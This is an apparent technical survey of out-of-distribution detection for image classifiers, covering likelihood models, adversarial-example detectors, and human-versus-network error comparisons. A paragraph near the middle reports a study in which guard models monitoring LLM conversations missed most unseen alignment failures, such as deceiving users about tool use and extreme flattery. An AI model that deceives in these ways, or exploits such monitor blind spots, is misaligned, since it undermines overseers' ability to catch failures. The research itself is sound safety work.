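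Models can be confident about unfamiliar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. Larger ImageNet networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Fooling images cause the same failure, but nobody designed these textures to cause it. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

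### Outlier exposure, ensembles and scale

Developers can also train the classifier to be uncertain about examples of unfamiliar images, which is called outlier exposure. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[L(f(x'),u)\big]$$

where $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of the outliers, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way. It became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also became less accurate, by more than 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not. The network had learned to be uncertain about many unusual images, including some that it should have classified.

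Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. One network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Ensembles rely on disagreement. If several networks fit the training data equally well but disagree about an input, the data probably don't settle the answer. The idea splits a prediction's total uncertainty into two parts:

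$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity of the input}}+\underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{disagreement between networks}}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and $I$ is mutual information. Li and colleagues object that disagreement disappears as the training set grows, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They trained the last layer of a network on more and more images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more data, the plausible versions of that layer converged and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse.

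The argument is sound for a single linear layer, but a whole network is more flexible. More data from the training distribution can't determine how whole networks behave on other inputs, so in principle they could keep disagreeing on those inputs. Whether they do in practice depends on how differently they turn out, and networks trained in the same way often make the same mistakes.

### The case for detectors

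Detectors have improved steadily on benchmarks. The critics' own results show that larger networks trained on more varied images detect unfamiliar ones better. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the MSP missed when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ViT-G/14, first trained on internet-scale data without labels | 56.2% | 48.0% |

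The oracle's error for the largest network on ImageNet-OOD was also only a little over 5%, so the network's features contain most of the information a detector needs. The remaining difficulty is finding that information without examples of unfamiliar inputs. A developer who can predict roughly which ones will arrive, such as a factory camera's usual false triggers, can supply those examples. Simple scores are also competitive with newer ones. Methods that combine features and logits beat the MSP and Mahalanobis scores on textures for many networks, but not consistently on the other two sets.

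Some of the progress is less impressive than it looks because the networks had already seen the test images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC rose sharply among those first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains the ImageNet-OOD images. Even the best entry in the table missed nearly half of the textures, so a user who relies on the MSP alone should expect many unfamiliar images to go undetected. The critique seems right about what the scores measure, but it doesn't show that a detector is useless when developers know which inputs they want it to detect.

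### Why a model of the data doesn't solve it

A classifier might be the wrong tool for flagging unfamiliar inputs. A generative model learns the probability density of the training images, $p(x)$, so a program could reject any image with low density. Bishop proposed this as a safeguard for neural networks in 1994.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether a generative model gives unfamiliar images a lower density. They trained Glow, which computes densities exactly, on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits per input value it needs to encode an image, where fewer bits mean a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs took 3.464 bits, while photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN, which was not in the training data, took only 2.389. Over 3,072 values the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the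 density of a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single flat colour took only 0.589 bits. Two other kinds of generative model also gave house numbers a higher density. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues explained this with an approximation. If the two sets of images have the same average, then

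$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log p(x)]\approx\frac12\sum_i h_i\,\big(\sigma^2_{q,i}-\sigma^2_{P,i}\big)$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the new images, $\sigma^2_{q,i}$ and $\sigma^2_{P,i}$ are the variances of input value $i$ in the two distributions, and $h_i$ is the curvature of the log-density. In a simplified version of Glow every $h_i$ is negative, whatever the weights. New images that vary less than the training images therefore get a higher density. House numbers have about the same average colour as CIFAR-10 photographs but less contrast, and the team's images became more probable when it moved their pixels towards grey. The approximation is crude, but it correctly predicted which of several image collections would get the higher density.

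Several researchers responded by using likelihood ratios. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is OOD rises with $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, so it depends on more than the density $p(x)$. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centered at 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the exact density of the familiar ones gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also treats large negative values as unusual. Scoring them by the ratio gives 0.92, the best possible.

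Ren and colleagues divided the density a model assigns to an input by that of a second model, trained on altered copies of the original data to capture the background. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images tend to get high densities and corrects for this with an estimate of each image's complexity. That correction is also a likelihood ratio, and it matched or beat the best detectors of the time. However, any such ratio still requires the developer to guess what unfamiliar images look like.

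Another response is that high density is not evidence that an image is typical. In a Gaussian distribution over 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each and its centre at a plain grey image, the density is highest at the centre. But almost every sample lies about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$ from the centre, give or take 0.7, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. Sampling from this distribution therefore almost never produces a plain grey image. Similarly, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number.

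Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that also rejects densities that are too high. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training set. It flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ is larger than for almost all batches of held-out familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, with false alarms in about 1% of cases. It flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. When Glow had learned photographs of celebrities' faces, its densities for faces and for CIFAR-10 photographs were nearly the same, so no threshold could separate them. The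 test is also weakest where a user may need it most, when a decision has to be made about a single image.

Whether an input is typical also depends on what the developer measures. In the bell-shaped cloud, the grey image is very unusual if we measure distance from the centre, but ordinary if we take the average of its values, since that average is close to 0 for almost every sample. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that typicality replaces one arbitrary choice with another. They also found that a better model of the data can be a worse detector. When they deliberately worsened the fit of bell-shaped clouds to the features of ImageNet photographs, detection of ImageNet-OOD images improved steadily.

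### Can a detector catch adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples don't come from the training distribution either, so a detector might catch them as OOD inputs. In 2018, Ma and colleagues proposed using local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the data vary in around one point. If $T_1<\dots<T_k$ are the distances from an input's internal values to those of its $k$ nearest neighbours, a common estimate is

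$$\hat d=\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right)^{-1}$$

When a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is about 1. Moving the point 10 units at right angles to the surface its neighbours lie on changes the distances to about 10.05, 10.20 and 10.77, and the estimate rises to about 16. If attacks push images off the data manifold, they should therefore raise the estimate, and Ma and colleagues did find higher values for adversarial examples in a network's hidden layers.

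*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) applies the idea to gradients. Its detector measures how the network's error on an image would change with each weight of the last layer, adds this list of numbers to a reference set from clean images, and estimates the dimension of the combined set. It flags the image if the estimate falls outside the 10th to 90th percentile range for clean images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 92.7% to 100% of adversarial images, depending on the attack.

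These figures overstate how well the detector would work in use. Its thresholds are set to reject about 20% of clean images, and the detection rates count only adversarial ones. The published algorithm also requires the image's label to compute the error, and the experiments kept the true label for attacked images. The error on the true label and its gradient are both close to zero when a network is right and confident, and large when an attack has fooled it. The detector therefore uses information that would directly reveal the mistake but isn't available for a new image. Razmjoo and colleagues also say that they focused mainly on attacks that don't try to evade the detector. Many earlier detectors have failed against adaptive attackers, who take the detector into account.

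### Detection is about as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed why such failures should be expected. Consider a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at a photograph if it labels the photograph correctly and, for every image within a budget $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Any such detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier that never rejects and is robust within $\epsilon/2$:

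1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has changed a photograph by at most $\epsilon/2$. A search of all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked one will always find an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original photograph. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label is correct. By the same reasoning, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

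The search is far too slow to run on a real network, so it isn't a practical defence. But it needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim that a detector is robust at one perturbation budget should therefore be about as surprising as a claim that a classifier is robust at half that budget. The table compares four detector claims with the best classifiers he knew of.

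| Detector | Dataset | Claimed robust accuracy, with rejection | Budget halved | Best classifier at the halved budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | at least 81% at $L_\infty$ 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% |
| Ma and colleagues, apparently local intrinsic dimension | MNIST | at least 99% at $L_2$ 4.2 | 2.1 | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 75% at $L_2$ 2.9 | 1.45 | 30% |
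| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | at least 66% at $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% |

Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The Mahalanobis claim is still out of reach, since the leading RobustBench network reaches only about 74% robust accuracy at the smaller budget of 8/255. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. One paper claimed its MNIST detector was robust at a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. At that budget, an attacker could turn a 3 into a real 8, which no detector should reject.

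The reduction doesn't prove any of these claims false, because unlimited computing power might make better classifiers possible. It also requires a distance measure in which two changes of size $\epsilon/2$ never add up to more than $\epsilon$. This holds for the norms but not for attacks that paste a patch over part of an image. For defenses with mathematically proven robustness, though, results fit the factor of two closely. One classifier has a proven robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector has 37% at 8/255.

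A classifier that is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust to perturbations of size $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input whenever some image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label, so it also rejects clean photographs that lie close to a boundary. Built from the leading RobustBench network, such a detector would be robust on about 74% of images at 16/255, but it would accept and correctly label only about 74% of clean images, whereas the network alone correctly labels 93.68%. Rejecting inputs therefore extends robustness to larger perturbations, but it still requires a robust classifier.

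### Unfamiliar conversations

Detectors for text have the same weakness. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, which label conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of bad behaviour out of the training data, such as extreme flattery and lying about the use of software tools. With a threshold that flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations, a guard model caught 38.8% of the new failures on average. An ensemble of five did no better (37.1%), because its members mostly agreed. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is, raised the average to 45.7%, but the combination still caught fewer than 3% of the conversations with insecure code or deception about tools. The internal values for some other failures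 lay along the same line as those for familiar safe and unsafe conversations, much as the dogs overlapped with the cats. With the Mahalanobis distance added, the guard model also flagged harmless unfamiliar inputs, including 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6% without lowering the share of failures caught, so developers can remove a false alarm with a few examples once they have seen it.

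## What counts as out-of-distribution for a person?

An input can be out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model but familiar to people, or the other way round. For example, a guard model might flag a harmless conversation because it is in Swahili. The model has correctly identified an input unlike most of its reference data, but the conversation is ordinary to millions of Swahili speakers.

The table sorts pictures by whether an image classifier trained only on ImageNet had similar images in its training set, and by whether most people have seen anything similar. For people, "distribution" here means visual experience.

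| | Similar images in the training set | No similar images in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Most people have seen something similar | A photograph of a golden retriever | A pencil sketch of a golden retriever; an adversarial example made from the photograph |
| Most people have not | A microscope picture of a nematode, a tiny worm with its own ImageNet class | A photograph broken up into bent vertical lines |

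The sketch and the adversarial example are in the same cell for different reasons. Anyone can tell a sketch from a photograph, but people have seen many sketches and know what they depict. The adversarial example contains a pattern that nobody has seen before, but people don't notice it when the perturbation budget is small.

Whether a picture is out-of-distribution depends on which person or network is the reference. Nematodes are unfamiliar to most people, but a biologist may have seen thousands of them. An adversarial example is in-distribution for an adversarially trained network, as long as the attack resembles those used in training. Sketches are probably familiar to a network trained on images from across the web, since its training data likely included plenty of them.

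Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this has already made one standard test misleading. The test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, compression artefacts and similar damage to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to networks trained on clean photographs, but the team easily found similar images in LAION, a huge collection of web pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure to such images during training rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. So the team made six artificial distortions, including the bent vertical lines in the table. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new images.

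The new distortions are also unfamiliar to people. Nineteen students saw each picture for up to two and a half seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The best networks did at least as well as the best students.

### Using difficulty as the yardstick

Researchers can only guess at what a person has seen, so *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures how out-of-distribution (OOD) images are for people by difficulty instead of experience. The less accurately people recognise a set of images, compared with undistorted images, the further OOD the set is for them.

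Their data come from modelvshuman, a benchmark described in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). It contains 85,120 answers from 90 people and covers 17 sets of altered images. Five sets each use a single kind of alteration, such as sketches, silhouettes or the cue-conflict images. The other twelve use distortions such as blur, noise or lower contrast, most of them at several strengths. As in the cue-conflict test, people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Several people saw the same images, so researchers can compare people and networks image by image.

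The team tested a few people on many images each in a laboratory, rather than many people online, so that it could check participants' eyesight and control the screen, timing and viewing distance.

Xu and colleagues used 14 of the sets, which gave them 65 conditions, each a distortion at one strength. For each condition they computed

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_{ud}}{s_{ud}},\qquad l=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

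Here $a$ is one person's accuracy and $l$ is its logit. $\bar l_d$ is the average logit on the distorted images, and $\bar l_{ud}$ and $s_{ud}$ are the average and standard deviation on undistorted ones. The formula is Glass's delta, a measure of effect size that uses only the baseline's standard deviation. If it also used the spread on the distorted images, a distortion that affected some people much more than others would seem milder just because its effects varied.

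The logit stretches the scale near 100%, so a drop from 95% to 90% counts nearly four times as much as a drop from 55% to 50%. As an invented example, suppose that people are right 95% of the time on undistorted images and 75% of the time on distorted ones, and that the baseline standard deviation is 0.5 on the logit scale:

$$\Delta=\frac{\ln(0.75/0.25)-\ln(0.95/0.05)}{0.5}=\frac{1.10-2.94}{0.5}\approx-3.7$$

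In the real data, the average baseline logit is 2.14 (about 89% accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. Someone guessing among the 16 categories would therefore score about −17, or 17 standard deviations below the average.

### Four regimes

Xu and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to all the scores and found that four curves were best by two standard criteria. They named the four groups reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. The reference group contains undistorted and lightly distorted images. Accuracy is moderately lower in the near group and drops further in the far group, at different rates for different distortions. The extreme group consists of exactly those conditions in which people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues leave it out of their comparisons with networks, because errors by people or networks mean little when the image is unrecognisable.

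The scale makes different types of distortion comparable. Certain strengths of blur, of removing coarse detail and of scrambling an image's local structure get about the same score, although the resulting images look very different. People's category confusions also tended to be more similar between two conditions in the same regime than between two conditions with the same type of distortion.

The boundaries between regimes depend on which strengths the benchmark happened to include. Xu and colleagues attribute the wide spread of the far group to the small number of conditions in that range.

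Each condition also has only four participants, compared with 28 baseline values. If those four vary as much as the baseline does, their average has a standard error of half a standard deviation, so a score of −3.7 could easily have been −2.7 or −4.7 with four other people. A difference that size hardly matters for scores near −17, but it could move a mild distortion from one regime to another.

People's accuracy differed significantly from the baseline in all but seven of the 65 conditions. Those seven included sketches and both 90-degree rotations of photographs. With so few participants, this is weak evidence of no difference. The corrected p-value for sketches was 0.016, just above the threshold of 0.01, so a larger study might well have shown that sketches are slightly harder than photographs.

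Networks can react very differently to the same changes. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues found that rotating images by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by 50%. The stronger the adversarial training, the worse the networks coped with random distortions in general.

### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Two observers can be equally accurate and still get different images wrong. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced for comparing people with networks, measures how far their mistakes coincide. It considers only whether each observer was right or wrong about each image. If $c_{obs}$ is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies, then

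$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}},\qquad c_{exp}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

$c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right, and 12 of their mistakes are on the same images. They are both right on 72 images and both wrong on 12, so $c_{obs}=0.84$. Since $c_{exp}=0.68$, $\kappa=0.16/0.32=0.5$. A $\kappa$ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

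Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, $\kappa$ equals the share of answers that one observer would have to copy from the other while answering the rest independently. In the example, it is as if the network had copied half of its answers from the person.

If the accuracies differ, $\kappa$ can't reach 1. For example, a person might be right on 90% of images and a network on 60%. Even if the network fails on every image the person gets wrong, $c_{obs}$ is only 0.70 and $c_{exp}$ is 0.58, so $\kappa$ is 0.29. A low value may therefore reflect a difference in accuracy more than a difference in which images are hard. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time, because $\kappa$ then equals the copied share regardless of the network's accuracy.

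Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 standard ImageNet networks on silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and cue-conflict images.

A year later, the modelvshuman benchmark compared 52 networks with people. The best networks, mostly trained on far more images, matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the benchmark's 17 image sets. The more accurate networks made errors more like people's on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images, but not on the other twelve sets.

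Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for each regime, using 31 networks of three kinds. They averaged error consistency with a measure of whether two observers give the same wrong answer when both get an image wrong. They then divided the result by the agreement between people, so a score of 1 would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

| Family | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
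|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Ahead of vision transformers | Behind both other families |
| Vision transformers | Behind both other families | Ahead of convolutional networks |
| Vision-language models | Ahead of vision transformers | Level with vision transformers |

No network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. Under heavy blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero.

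These results don't isolate the effect of a network's design. The convolutional networks learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models learned from much larger collections of captioned images, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the difference comes from training. (Their "vision transformers" also include EfficientNet, which is a convolutional network.)

The values of $\kappa$ are also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by recalculating $\kappa$ on many resamples of the images. With 400 images, the 95% interval for a single pair of observers is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 benchmark. Most conditions have 160 to 640 images. When they applied the method to the whole benchmark, the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between individual networks were not statistically significant.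 The family comparison averages out some noise by pooling many networks and conditions, but it can't average out the peculiarities of the participants, because every network is compared with the same few people.

### Hard is not the same as unfamiliar

A photograph at 1% of its original contrast falls in the extreme regime because people can't tell what it shows, but it looks like a nearly uniform grey rectangle, which is a familiar sight. A heavily blurred street is also hard to make out, but short-sighted people see streets that way without their glasses. A cat with green fur and a top hat is unfamiliar but easy to recognise.

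The difficulty score therefore measures whether people still put an image in its correct category, not whether they have experience of such images or notice that they differ from ordinary ones. It also applies only to images seen for a fifth of a second. With more time, people would probably recognise some of the distorted images they missed, and those images would then count as closer to the reference.

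The score doesn't work for images of new classes, because computing accuracy requires a right answer among the 16 categories. So the spectrum covers covariate shift but not semantic shift.

A person's uncertainty about the label is no better a sign of novelty than a network's, which Li and colleagues criticised detectors for relying on. This doesn't matter for comparing networks with people at equal difficulty, as Xu and colleagues wanted to do. But a detector built to match Xu and colleagues' score would reject foggy photographs of dogs and have no basis for judging an unknown animal.

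### What should a detector flag?

Researchers have proposed at least three rules for what a detector should flag: only inputs from new classes, every input the model gets wrong, or every input on which the model's answer differs from what people would say. The table applies these rules to a classifier with one class for dogs and one for cats, but none for capacitors.

| Input and the model's answer | New classes only | Model's mistakes | Disagreement with people |
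|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog, "dog" | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Photograph of a dog, "cat" | Keep | Flag | Flag |
| Sketch of a dog, "dog" | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Adversarial example of a dog, "cat" | Keep | Flag | Flag |
| Photograph of a capacitor, "cat" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Attacked dog photograph that now looks like a cat to people, "cat" | Keep | Flag, if the test set still has the label "dog" | Keep |

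Each rule suits a different purpose. A developer who wants to retrain the model on new categories needs to find inputs that belong to them, while someone who relies on the model's answers wants to know about mistakes, whatever their cause.

Deciding what counts as a new class takes human judgement. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) wanted images that differ from ImageNet's 1,000 classes only in what they show, not in how they look. They started with the larger collection those classes come from and removed every category broader or narrower than one of those classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ImageNet class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because categories such as "herbivore" overlap with ImageNet's animals in ways that the category tree doesn't record. Then they spent 20 hours looking for classes that people can't tell apart by eye.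 For example, violas look like violins, and nearly all the pictures in the class "aqualung" show scuba divers, who have their own ImageNet class. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

Whether an input counts as out-of-distribution can depend on what the classifier has learned. If its only classes are "dog" and "vehicle", it may in effect separate animals from vehicles. A cat then belongs to a new class by name, but for this classifier it could equally be an unusual-looking member of the "dog" class.

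In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed the rule based on disagreement, under which a detector should reject an input when the model's prediction doesn't match what people expect, and keep it otherwise, however strange the input looks. The researchers used test-set labels instead of asking people what they expected, so in practice the rule flags the model's mistakes.

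The two rules give different results when the label is not what people would say. The last row of the table shows such a case, and Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds among attacked CIFAR-10 images. The rules also differ on images too distorted for anyone to recognise. A model that gives the right label for such an image has made no mistake under one rule, but the other rule has no human answer to compare it with.

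If an input counts as OOD whenever the classifier gets it wrong, the definition no longer refers to the training distribution. A sketch that one network labels correctly and another mislabels is OOD only for the second, and it stops being OOD if retraining corrects the label. This definition is reasonable if the aim is to avoid relying on wrong answers, but the result depends on the classifier as much as on the detector.

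### The same images, a different ranking

Yang and colleagues scored the same images under two of these rules. They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and the table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors. In the two photograph columns, the test images are ImageNet photographs and photographs from new classes. In the other two columns, sketches of objects from ImageNet's classes replace the ImageNet photographs.

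| Detector | Photographs, flag new classes | Photographs, flag mistakes | Sketches, flag new classes | Sketches, flag mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.869 | 0.464 | 0.768 |
| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.841 | 0.410 | 0.726 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.399 | 0.709 |
| ViM, which combines features and logits | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.318 | 0.647 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.659 | 0.307 | 0.510 |
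| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.263 | 0.472 |

On photographs, the largest logit is slightly better than the maximum softmax probability at flagging new classes and clearly worse at flagging mistakes. The images and scores are the same in both tests. The only difference is that a detector should keep the ImageNet photographs the classifier mislabels when the target is new classes, and flag them when the target is mistakes.

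An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking of detectors. Detectors A and B both give unusualness scores of 0.1 and 0.4 to two correctly labelled photographs and 0.5 to a photograph from a new class. They differ only on a mislabelled photograph, which gets 0.6 from A and 0.3 from B. For flagging new classes, A has an AUROC of 2/3 and B has 1. For flagging mistakes, which include the new-class photograph, A has 1 and B has 3/4.

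Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in the real scores. Compared with the MSP, the largest logit improves the AUROC for new classes by making mislabelled ImageNet photographs look more ordinary, not by making new classes look more unusual. Someone worried about mistakes would want the mislabelled photographs to look more unusual.

Zhu and colleagues found an even larger reversal with a ResNet-50 and four collections of images from new classes. They measured the share of those images accepted as familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. When all of ImageNet's validation photographs counted as familiar, the MSP was 27.54% worse than GradNorm, a detector based on gradients. When only the photographs that the network labelled correctly counted as familiar, the MSP was 16.55% better. The network is often unsure about photographs that it mislabels, so the MSP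 threshold has to be very lenient to accept 95% of a set that includes them.

They then tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers, measuring the share of test images each detector handled wrongly, either by rejecting a correct answer or by accepting a mistake. No detector consistently beat the MSP by much, although it is the oldest and simplest of the nine. The error share has its own weakness, because it depends on the mix of test images. A detector that rejects everything gets a perfect score on a set containing only new classes, and one that rejects nothing does well on ordinary photographs if the classifier is accurate.

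### Sketches, as detectors and people treat them

The sketch columns in the table are more surprising. When the target is new classes, every detector has an AUROC below 0.5, so it is more likely to flag a sketch of a class the network was trained on than a photograph of a new class. The newer detectors do worse here than the MSP.

A smaller change in appearance can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a network had labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. The network gave the zoomed image the same label with 98% confidence, but three detectors scored it as much more unusual than the original. The ViM score ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the images from new classes, and the zoomed image as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

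Part of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should rate no image as more familiar than any other. They did treat the new classes as no more unusual than ImageNet photographs, but they still tended to flag blurred images as unusual and accept noisy ones as familiar.

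None of these studies compares detectors' scores with people's ratings of how unusual an image looks. The nearest substitute is a comparison across two of them, because the sketches in modelvshuman come from the same collection as those that Yang and colleagues used. People's accuracy on the sketches did not differ significantly from their accuracy on undistorted images, while the detectors scored the sketches as more unusual than photographs of new classes. However, accuracy doesn't measure how unusual an image looks to people. Someone might well find a sketch of a dog more unusual than a photograph of a capacitor and still have no trouble recognising the dog.
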